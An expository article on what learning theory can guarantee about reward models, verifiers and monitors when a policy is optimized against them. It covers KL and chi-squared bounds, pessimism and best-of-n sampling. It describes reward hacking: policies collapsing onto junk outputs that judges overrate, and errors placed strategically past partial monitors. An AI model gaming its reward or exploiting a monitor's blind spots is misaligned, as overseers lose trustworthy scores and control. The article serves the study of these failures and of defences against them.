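# What a learned reward model or monitor can guarantee when a policy chooses its inputs

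## A learned judge and a policy that chooses its inputs

Developers of AI systems often train one model on the scores of another. The model being trained is the policy. Given a prompt or situation, it defines a probability distribution over outputs, such as a chatbot's replies to a question or a coding agent's next actions. The scoring model is a learned judge. People call it a reward model when its scores stand in for human preferences, a verifier when it checks whether an answer is right, and a monitor when it checks a running system for harmful behavior. All three learn from labeled examples and get some inputs wrong.

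Developers usually certify a judge by measuring its error on held-out examples that resemble its training data. But the policy's outputs are the judge's inputs, so training the policy for high scores changes what the judge has to score and favors outputs that the judge overrates. Reward model exploitation, also known as reward hacking, occurs when the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Determining which guarantees still hold under this training is a problem for learning theory, the mathematical study of when a model fitted to examples will predict new cases correctly.

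### How a score becomes an objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, shows the loop plainly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then show annotators pairs of replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model $r(x, y)$ that scores reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual fit takes the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, so only differences between scores carry meaning. In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

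$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \tau \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own replies. The second term penalizes the policy, with weight $\tau$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model from the first stage.

After each batch, the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable, samples from the changed policy and sends the new replies to the judge. In the basic pipeline, nobody adds human labels while this runs. Saying that the policy "chooses" the judge's inputs is shorthand for this process, which requires no intention on the policy's part.

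### The ordinary guarantee

The standard guarantee for a learned predictor is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) covers the case where training and test examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner returns a predictor whose error on that distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. The $\delta$ accounts for the chance of an unlucky training set. A large held-out test supports the same kind of claim more directly. For a judge, the relevant distribution is the reference distribution, meaning the outputs on which developers trained and tested it. These often come from the policy before optimization.

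Suppose a judge is wrong on 0.1% of outputs drawn from a reference distribution, and every error is a bad output that gets a top score. If a policy is trained against this judge until it produces only outputs from that 0.1%, the judge will give all of them top scores, and its error rate on the policy's outputs will be 100%. The certified 0.1% error rate is still correct for the reference distribution, but it guarantees nothing about outputs drawn from any other distribution.

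Liu and colleagues describe this with an error function, the gap between the learned reward and true utility for each output. A test measures the average gap over the reference distribution, but optimization depends on the gap at the outputs with the highest learned reward. Selecting for the highest learned reward tends to favor outputs whose learned reward exceeds their true utility.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

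The density ratio of an output is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference distribution. KL divergence, the penalty in the objective above, is the average logarithm of this ratio over the optimized policy's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The table gives both quantities for the judge with the 0.1% flaw, assuming that the policy shifts probability between flawed and sound outputs but keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same.

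| Share of the policy's outputs that hit the flaw | Density ratio on flawed outputs | Density ratio on all others | KL divergence (nats) | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 0.014 | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.50 | 2.76 | 50% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 6.91 | 100% |

KL divergence rises slowly at first. By the time it reaches 0.37 nats, the judge's error has already grown a hundredfold, so when the flaw is rare, a small KL divergence is weak evidence that the error is small. The penalty for complete collapse into the flaw is finite, at 6.91 times $\tau$, and if the extra reward exceeds that, the objective favors the collapse. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from a real training run. The policy degenerated into openers such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning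 after them, and the judge kept rewarding them as KL divergence surged.

In every row, the error rate equals the density ratio on flawed outputs times 0.1%. This follows from covariate shift, the assumption that the distribution of inputs changes but each input's true label does not. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) states that, under this assumption, the expected loss on the new distribution equals the expected loss on the old one with each case weighted by its density ratio. Bounds on how much worse a frozen judge can get start from this identity.

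Covariate shift is a natural assumption for a verifier of math answers, since whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. The assumption is less safe for a monitor that sees only part of what an agent does. Two policies can leave the same visible trace but differ in what the monitor doesn't see, so the correct label for that trace can depend on which policy produced it.

### Changed inputs and changed outcomes

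A judge's predictions can also affect the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, named such predictions "performative". A common example is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default, and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, separate two effects in it. The prediction can change the outcome, because applicants with a high predicted risk may get higher interest rates, which make them more likely to default. It can also change the model's inputs, because applicants may learn what the model rewards and alter their payment patterns. The first effect occurs alone when a school district predicts which students will fail to graduate and spends more on them. This improves their chances of graduating but leaves their records unchanged.

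A reward model inside a training loop mostly affects which inputs it receives. Its scores determine which replies become common, but they don't change whether a reply is good. A monitor can affect both its inputs and the outcomes it forecasts. If it forecasts damage from an agent's next step and an operator blocks that step, the damage never happens and the forecast looks mistaken. Reweighting by density ratios does not correct for outcomes that respond to forecasts, so these need separate treatment.

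### From a fixed distribution to an adaptive adversary

The conditions a guarantee must withstand depend on how the inputs are chosen. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, observed that theorists had focused on two extremes: independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an opponent who presents the worst possible case every round. They argued that neither describes the real world well, and analyzed opponents with restricted moves. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, model the whole range as one game. Each round, an opponent picks a distribution from an allowed set, the environment draws an input from it, and the learner predicts a label and then sees the true one.

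If the allowed set holds a single distribution, the inputs come from a fixed source and the PAC setting returns. A bounded shift is stronger: the opponent may use any distribution whose density ratio to some base stays under a cap. With a cap of 10, the error of the judge in the table cannot exceed 1%. Remove the cap, and timing starts to matter a great deal. An oblivious adversary fixes all its choices before the interaction starts, as someone does who writes a list of attack prompts without ever querying the monitor. An adaptive adversary makes each choice after seeing the learner's past predictions. (Timing and distance are really separate dials, and Blanchard and Kpotufe also study restricted opponents of both kinds.)

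A learner can use independent draws to learn a rule that labels every number below some threshold positive and the rest negative. But if an opponent can choose any distributions it likes, no learner can guarantee that its average regret, its average excess loss over the best fixed rule, shrinks toward zero.

A policy in training doesn't fit any single rung of this ladder. It is adaptive in form because it responds to the judge's earlier scores. The KL penalty holds it near the reference policy only on average, so density ratios can still be very large on rare outputs. Gradient descent also searches much more crudely than a mathematical opponent who always knows the worst available input.

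### Guarantees and impossibility proofs

A guarantee against every adaptive adversary covers any policy, because the theorem already allows for any sequence of inputs the policy could produce. If the theorem's other conditions hold, it doesn't matter how the policy was trained or how capable it is. An impossibility proof, by contrast, shows that some sequence of inputs defeats the learner, but not whether training would ever lead a policy to produce that sequence.

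In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured this gap. They trained a small language model on math problems with another language model as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 categories of junk answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{". The flaws were real, but only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model fell into any of the 14 categories. In three control runs with the most vulnerable judge, the policy did not exploit it in 300 training steps.

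The researchers then used fine-tuning to plant the junk answers in the policy, at shares between 0.3% and 4% per pattern. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest "exposure", which is the rate at which the starting policy produced the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate took over first in only 6. Accuracy was an even worse guide. One verifier with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one.

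These figures allow a rough calculation for the 0.1% flaw. Each training step used 256 responses, so a single pattern that made up the whole 0.1%, and that the judge always accepted, would earn about 0.26 rewards per step. No pattern that earned less than 1.92 per step took over in the main runs, so the policy would probably not have discovered this one within 300 steps. Longer training could still discover it. Winning patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they took over. At 0.26 per step, with some acceleration as training reinforces the pattern, this one would reach the same total after several hundred to a few thousand steps. This estimate is based on one 1.5-billion-parameter policy and on planted patterns from a known list, and a larger policy may well find flaws that nobody listed.

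### Four questions for any guarantee

How useful a guarantee is to someone who trains or deploys a policy depends on who picks the inputs, which true labels the judge receives, and whether the bound limits errors on average or in each case. It also depends on whether the judge may abstain and hand the case to a person, a check that uses more resources, or a safe default.

A policy may choose some parts of an input but not others. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes verifiers that, for any problem they handle correctly, are sound on every possible line of reasoning about it. This guarantee holds however the policy rewrites its reasoning, but it does not extend to a change in the mix of problems.

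The main difficulty is getting labels. In the game above, the learner receives the true label after every round, whereas a frozen reward model gets no corrections. Labels can also arrive late. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn who defaulted. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that a reliable automatic way to obtain the labels would make the classifier unnecessary.

Safety researchers have focused most on the distinction between average and individual errors. Learning theory usually guarantees success in a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of cases, and the standard theory treats the remaining $\varepsilon$ as falling at random according to the data distribution. In a May 2025 post on its alignment research, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote that the worst case for safety is a sufficiently advanced model that could "strategically control the failures". Retraining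 during deployment doesn't remove the problem. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, an agenda of open research problems, notes that retraining gives only an average-case bound, which still allows single errors.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a structured argument for the safety of an AI research agent, deals with this by assuming the worst about every remaining error, including that the errors may form one coordinated plan. The argument then depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause real harm. At an error rate of 0.1%, an agent that takes 2,000 actions gets about two bad ones through. A bound on the average error rate is therefore enough if sabotaging a research paper takes twenty bad actions and separate runs cannot combine their errors. The argument fails if a single bad action can do the damage, so the sketch is restricted to low-stakes settings.

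Allowing abstention can make an otherwise unattainable bound attainable. However, UK AISI notes that when a system declines difficult cases, its responses to them also drop out of training. Evaluators also have to count abstentions, because a judge can avoid all errors by abstaining on every case.

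## How far a frozen judge's test error carries over to an optimized policy

When developers freeze a judge after testing it, the test error is the main evidence of its quality. That evidence carries over to an optimized policy's outputs if something limits how far optimization has moved the policy. How much carries over depends heavily on how one measures that movement.

### Bounds from the density ratio

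Take a single prompt, and let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the density ratio of reply $y$. Let $e(y)$ equal 1 if the judge gets $y$ wrong and 0 otherwise, so that the test error $\varepsilon$ is the average of $e$ over the reference distribution. Under covariate shift, the judge's error on the policy's replies is

$$\mathrm{err}_\pi = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)\,e(y).$$

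If no reply is more than $W$ times likelier under the new policy than under the reference policy, replacing every $w(y)$ with $W$ cannot decrease the sum, so $\mathrm{err}_\pi \le W\varepsilon$. Picking the best of $n$ samples from the reference policy caps the ratio at $n$. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no built-in cap. The bound also requires the reference policy to give some probability to everything the new policy produces. Language models formally satisfy this because they give every string of tokens some probability, but the ratios can be extremely large.

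Reward models output scores, so a bound on the average error in the score is often more useful. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive one from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its factors. With $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $r^*$ for the true one,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\right| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w\,(\hat r - r^*)]\right| \le \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(\hat r - r^*)^2]}.$$

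Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average density ratio under the policy, minus one. For the earlier judge with the 0.1% flaw, suppose each mistake counts as an error of size 1. When 10% of the policy's replies hit the flaw, $\chi^2$ is 9.8 and the bound is 10.4%. When every reply hits it, $\chi^2$ is 999 and the bound is 100%, which equals the true error. The bound is loose only near the start of optimization. For a policy that hasn't changed, it gives 3.2%, while the true error is 0.1%.

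Tang and colleagues also split the movement term into the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for replies. Training changes only the replies, but deployment can also change the mix of prompts. The mean squared error is hard to measure because annotators usually say which of two replies they prefer, which doesn't directly show how far each score is from the truth.

A KL limit gives a much weaker bound. Sort all replies into those the judge gets right and those it gets wrong. Merging outcomes into groups never increases KL divergence, so if the judge is wrong on a share $p$ of the policy's replies,

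$$p \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad p \le \frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The test error now appears only inside a logarithm. For the 0.1% flaw, a KL limit of 1 nat allows an error rate as high as 22%, and 2 nats allow 39%. An error rate of 100% requires $\ln(1000) \approx 6.9$ nats. Over a 300-token reply that is 0.023 nats per token, so a KL limit that looks modest can allow this.

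To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% under a policy with a budget of 1 nat, a developer needs a test error below about 2 in a million. Each further nat lowers that limit by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At 2 nats the limit is $8 \times 10^{-11}$, and confirming with 95% confidence that the test error is below it would take nearly 40 billion labeled examples with no errors.

### How low the test error would have to be

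*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a very small test error is enough to ensure a good policy, without measuring how far the policy moves from the training distribution. Test error here is the average absolute gap between learned and true reward, as a fraction of the true reward's range. The outcome is measured by the policy's shortfall in true reward, scaled so that the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The paper calls this shortfall regret, in a different sense from regret in online learning. A training distribution is safe, for a given test error $\varepsilon$ and shortfall $L$, if every policy that is optimal under a reward model with error at most $\varepsilon$ has a shortfall below $L$.

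Their positive theorem assumes that the training distribution gives some probability to every possible input. Some $\varepsilon$ is then small enough to make the distribution safe, because a shrinking average error eventually forces the reward model to be nearly right everywhere. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition, which for a single prompt and a single reply comes down to

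$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \min_y D(y),$$

where $D(y)$ is the training probability of reply $y$. The condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. The theorem is correct, but nobody could ever check that a language model's judge meets its condition.

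The negative theorem fixes $\varepsilon$ and $L$ in advance. Suppose some bad policy has a shortfall of at least $L$, and its possible outputs have a combined training probability below $\varepsilon$. Then some reward model overrates exactly these outputs, is right about all others, and still passes the test. Fluri's example is a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests but answers them in an odd style, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no outputs in common, no training distribution is safe, because their probabilities sum to at most one, so at least one policy must get $\varepsilon$ or less. At a test error of 0.1%, a thousand distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough.

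Fluri and colleagues extended both results to training with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalized objective, a low enough test error guarantees that training improves on that policy. For any fixed test error, training can still fail if the bad outputs are rare enough, and how rare they must be depends on the penalty. With human preference data and a KL penalty, training can fail if each prompt has just one sufficiently unlikely bad reply.

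This last condition arises because the theorem places no ceiling on the learned reward. The rarer a reply is, the more a reward model can overrate it without raising its average error, and this can outweigh the larger KL penalty for reaching rarer replies. If a developer clips all scores to a fixed range, the overrating is limited, and the outcome depends on how the range compares with the weight of the penalty.

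### The policy that a KL penalty produces

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy exponentially,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\tau},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tau \ln Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

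Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. If scores span a range $R$, the density ratio under $\pi^*$ is at most $e^{R/\tau}$. A KL penalty with clipped scores therefore guarantees $\mathrm{err}_\pi \le e^{R/\tau}\varepsilon$. At $R = 5\tau$ and a test error of 0.1%, this limits the error to 15%. At $R = 10\tau$, the factor is 22,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

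Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a judge much like the one with the 0.1% flaw. The reference policy produces bad outputs with probability $\varepsilon$, and the judge scores them higher than good ones by a margin $\gamma$. Bad outputs make up at least half of the optimized policy's outputs once $\gamma/\tau$ reaches $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 6.9 for a 0.1% flaw. They also show that the resulting loss in the true regularized objective is at most the product of three factors: $1/(2\tau)$, the variance of the judge's error, and the largest density ratio among policies optimized for blends of the true and learned rewards. The variance on reference samples is small because the flaw is rare, but the density ratio grows exponentially.

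It is hard to reach high reward without lowering $\tau$, the weight on the KL penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that coming within a small distance of the best achievable reward requires shrinking $\tau$ in proportion to that distance. The policy is then so weakly constrained that the best responses can become exponentially rarer before the penalty reverses the decline. The analysis uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause this.

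Clipping also prevents a failure that can occur when rewards are unbounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied unbounded rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They proved that some policies then get arbitrarily high learned reward at a KL divergence near zero. Their construction raises the total probability of outputs with reward around $t$ to about $c/t$. This adds roughly $c$ to the average reward, and the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows. If the heavy tail comes from the judge's errors, true quality can stay at the level of the reference policy. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, though, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

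### Chi-squared penalties and pessimism

A chi-squared penalty penalizes the density ratio itself, while a KL penalty penalizes its logarithm. The table compares the exact optima under the two penalties for the 0.1% flaw, when the judge overrates flawed replies by a margin $\gamma$. The penalties are $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}$ and $\tau\chi^2/2$.

| Margin $\gamma/\tau$ | Flawed share with a KL penalty | Flawed share with a chi-squared penalty |
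|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.40% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.60% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.80% |
| 10 | 96% | 1.1% |
| 20 | more than 99.9% | 2.1% |

The same arithmetic applies if the rare replies really are better by $\gamma$. At a margin of $10\tau$, the chi-squared optimum raises the share of these excellent replies from 0.1% to only 1.1%, whereas the KL optimum raises it to 96%. A penalty that depends only on rarity applies equally to replies that are really better and replies that exploit the judge's errors, so one drawback of the stronger guarantee is slower improvement.

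The justification for paying it comes from pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy has to learn from a fixed dataset. A pessimistic learner scores each option by a lower confidence bound, which is its estimated reward minus a margin for error. A reply with an estimated reward of 8, give or take 3, counts as 5 and loses to a reply with an estimate of 7, give or take 1. For whole policies, suppose $u(\pi)$ is a valid margin for the average reward of $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ maximize the estimated reward minus $u$. Then for any other policy $\pi'$,

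$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - u(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat r] - u(\pi') \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^*] - 2u(\pi').$$

The chosen policy's own margin drops out, leaving only the margin of the comparison policy $\pi'$. The chosen policy is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even though the learner searched through many policies whose rewards it had badly overestimated.

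The Cauchy–Schwarz bound supplies a valid margin, and since $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$,

$$\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\cdot \mathrm{MSE}} \;\le\; \frac{\tau}{2}\,(1 + \chi^2) + \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2\tau},$$

where MSE is the judge's mean squared error on the reference distribution. Apart from terms that are the same for every policy, the right-hand side is the chi-squared penalty, so training with that penalty amounts to pessimism. A KL penalty supports a similar argument, but its leftover term is $\tau$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{(\hat r - r^*)/\tau}$ over the reference distribution, which can be large even when the mean squared error is tiny. For a 0.1% flaw that the judge overrates by $20\tau$, the leftover is $0.7\tau$ with the chi-squared penalty and about $13\tau$ with KL.

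Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The method changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With $n$ pairs, the resulting policy falls short of any comparison policy by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the comparison policy's average density ratio. For DPO, the corresponding quantity is the largest average density ratio among all candidate policies.

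The paper's preprint, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), illustrates the difference with four possible replies. The reference policy gives a decent reply half the time, each of two unusual replies with probability $1/(2n)$, and a worthless reply otherwise. One unusual reply is excellent and the other is worthless, but there is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, so the reward model may confuse them. If it does, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.05$, a KL-regularized policy puts 96% of its probability on the worthless unusual reply. Its average true reward is 0.02, against 0.25 for the reference policy. The chi-squared method puts at most 2% on that reply. A larger $\tau$ would protect the KL policy from this error, but would also keep it from concentrating on the decent reply.

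The guarantee requires that preferences follow the sigmoid model that reward-model training assumes and that the class of policies contain the regularized optimum. Its constants grow exponentially with the range of the true reward. The best $\tau$ depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and a safe default gives a shortfall proportional to $C$, while the tuned value gives one proportional to $\sqrt{C}$.

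Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached a chi-squared penalty from a different assumption, that proxy and true reward have a correlation $\rho > 0$ under a base policy. Measuring each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, they proved that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, a policy that gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward at a $\chi^2$ of 9 must gain at least 0.77 standard deviations of true reward. At a $\chi^2$ of 25, the same proxy gain guarantees no gain in true reward. For agents that act over many steps, $\chi^2$ must compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action in it. Comparing only the choices made in a given situation is not enough, because small changes in behavior can accumulate and lead to very different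 situations.

The experiments support that distinction more clearly than any advantage of chi-squared over KL. In a simulator of insulin dosing, penalties on the situations and actions reached gave a true reward of about −48 thousand with either divergence. Penalties on action choices alone gave −73 to −75 thousand, no better than the base policy, and with no penalty the reward fell to −599 thousand. For a language model, with a larger reward model's scores used as the true reward, the median reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, against 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five seeds, so the gap between the two penalties could easily be noise.

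### Proxies that no policy can exploit

All these guarantees depend on limiting how far the policy moves. A developer might instead look for a proxy reward that is imperfect but safe to optimize however far the policy moves. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another under one function and strictly lower under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

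"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policy must be a fixed list of rooms, but hackable if the policy can be random. It then scores a robot that cleans only the attic (proxy reward 1, true reward 1) above one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time (proxy reward 0.9, true reward 1.9).

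Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities, then a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all those policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and two non-constant linear functions that never disagree on an open set must rank everything in it alike. A KL budget does not change this result, because the policies within any positive budget of a full-support reference policy include an open set.

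For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result also requires that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line. If they do, a linear reward can only preserve the policies' order, reverse it or rank them all equal, so no proxy can be both imperfect and safe. The paper also extends the impossibility result to learned world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. On any open set of policies, a world model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the real environment ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Even for finite sets, there is no general guarantee that a safe imperfect world model exists.

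These theorems address whether a reversal exists, but the reversal may be tiny, so the 2026 paper also works out when all reversals in world models stay below a chosen size. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and at most a 1% error in any predicted transition, no reversal exceeds one unit of reward if the effective planning horizon is 11 steps or less. But the 1% limit has to hold for every situation and action, including those the policy might steer toward, and an average test error can't establish that.

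### How close training comes to the worst case

The negative theorems cover every reward model with a given test error, while training produces one model and one policy. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and that nobody yet knows how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from the failures the theorems describe. In control runs by Lyu and colleagues, a policy did not exploit a very vulnerable judge during 300 steps of training, which is evidence that training does not always find the failures the theorems allow.

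Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. On ordinary text from a language model, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They then used a gradient-based search to find token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of replies would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The favorable theorem also requires errors to be independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

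Modeling how a judge learns gives a more precise answer. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs and a true reward that depends on a single hidden direction. The network first finds the direction and then fits the shape of the reward along it, giving extra weight to high-reward examples. Because the errors come from learning rather than an adversary, the paper can bound the true reward lost by the exponentially reweighted policy. Even without an adversary, the bound allows only limited optimization. It holds for a limited range of $\tau$, because lowering $\tau$ favors better outputs but also amplifies the learning error exponentially. The range is narrower if an imperfect proxy supplies the weights for the fit. Real language is also far less orderly than the setting analyzed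 here.

Other researchers try to detect unreliable scores during training. Many training algorithms sample several replies to a prompt and compare each reply's score with the group's average. The difference is called the advantage, and its sign determines whether training makes the reply more or less likely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip that sign. This certified radius is the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the reply's internal features and the group's average features. A reply with an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 2 has a radius of 0.25.

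The method multiplies each reply's update by 1 − t/r, where t is a chosen threshold and r is the reply's radius. With a threshold of 0.1, the reply above keeps 60% of its influence, and a reply whose radius is below the threshold has its update reversed. This is a form of pessimism that needs neither extra reward models nor the original training data. On summarization and instruction-following tasks, the method beat an ensemble of reward models and other baselines in most settings, as judged by a stronger reward model.

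The certificate covers changes to the reward model's final layer and has no direct connection to true reward. If a judge confidently overrates a junk reply because the judge's features are wrong, the advantage and the radius can both be large, and training will reinforce the reply at nearly full strength. A policy can likewise exploit a misleading feature in an ensemble when all the members agree on it.

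## Picking the best of n samples: reward model exploitation computed exactly

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Developers use it to get better answers from extra computation without retraining the model. It is the simplest policy that chooses the judge's inputs, and it has exact formulas for many quantities that theorists can only bound in reinforcement learning.

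### How far best-of-n moves the policy

An output can be selected only if it appears among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its reference probability. The density ratio of the best-of-$n$ distribution to the reference distribution is therefore at most $n$.

To get the KL divergence, give each output a quantile $u$, the share of reference outputs that score below it. If no two outputs tie, the quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below $u$ only if all $n$ draws fall below $u$, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the winner's quantile a density of $n u^{n-1}$. A single draw has density 1, so $n u^{n-1}$ is also the density ratio, and

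$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties can only reduce the KL divergence. The average density ratio under the new policy is $n^2/(2n-1)$, which is about $n/2$ for large $n$, so it grows roughly in proportion to $n$, while the KL divergence grows only as $\log n$.

If the judge with the 0.1% flaw scores every flawed output above all the others, best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever the n samples include at least one. This happens with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$.

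| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of returning a flawed output | Highest chance that the KL divergence alone allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 29% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | more than 99.9% | 100% |

At $n = 100$, a developer who knows only the KL divergence has to allow for an error rate of up to 62%. A developer who knows that the policy is best-of-n can use the cap on the density ratio to lower that bound to 10%, which is very close to the true worst case. The flaw starts to dominate when $n$ reaches about $1/\varepsilon$.

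### An exact formula for true reward

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of outputs at score quantile $u$. Once the winner's quantile is known, the losing draws say nothing more about its true reward, so the expected true reward of best-of-n is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases an audit of reward models on this known identity. At $n = 64$, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. Benchmarks usually grade a judge by an average over all its outputs, and a defect in that top 1% barely changes the average.

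The formula depends only on the ranks of the scores, so recalibrating a judge to match observed frequencies changes nothing if the order stays the same. The judge's own evaluation of the result is also uninformative, because the winner outscores a fresh draw with probability $n/(n+1)$ even if the judge is worthless (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026, *Privacy Without Regret*).

The gain from one more sample has its own formula:

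$$V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

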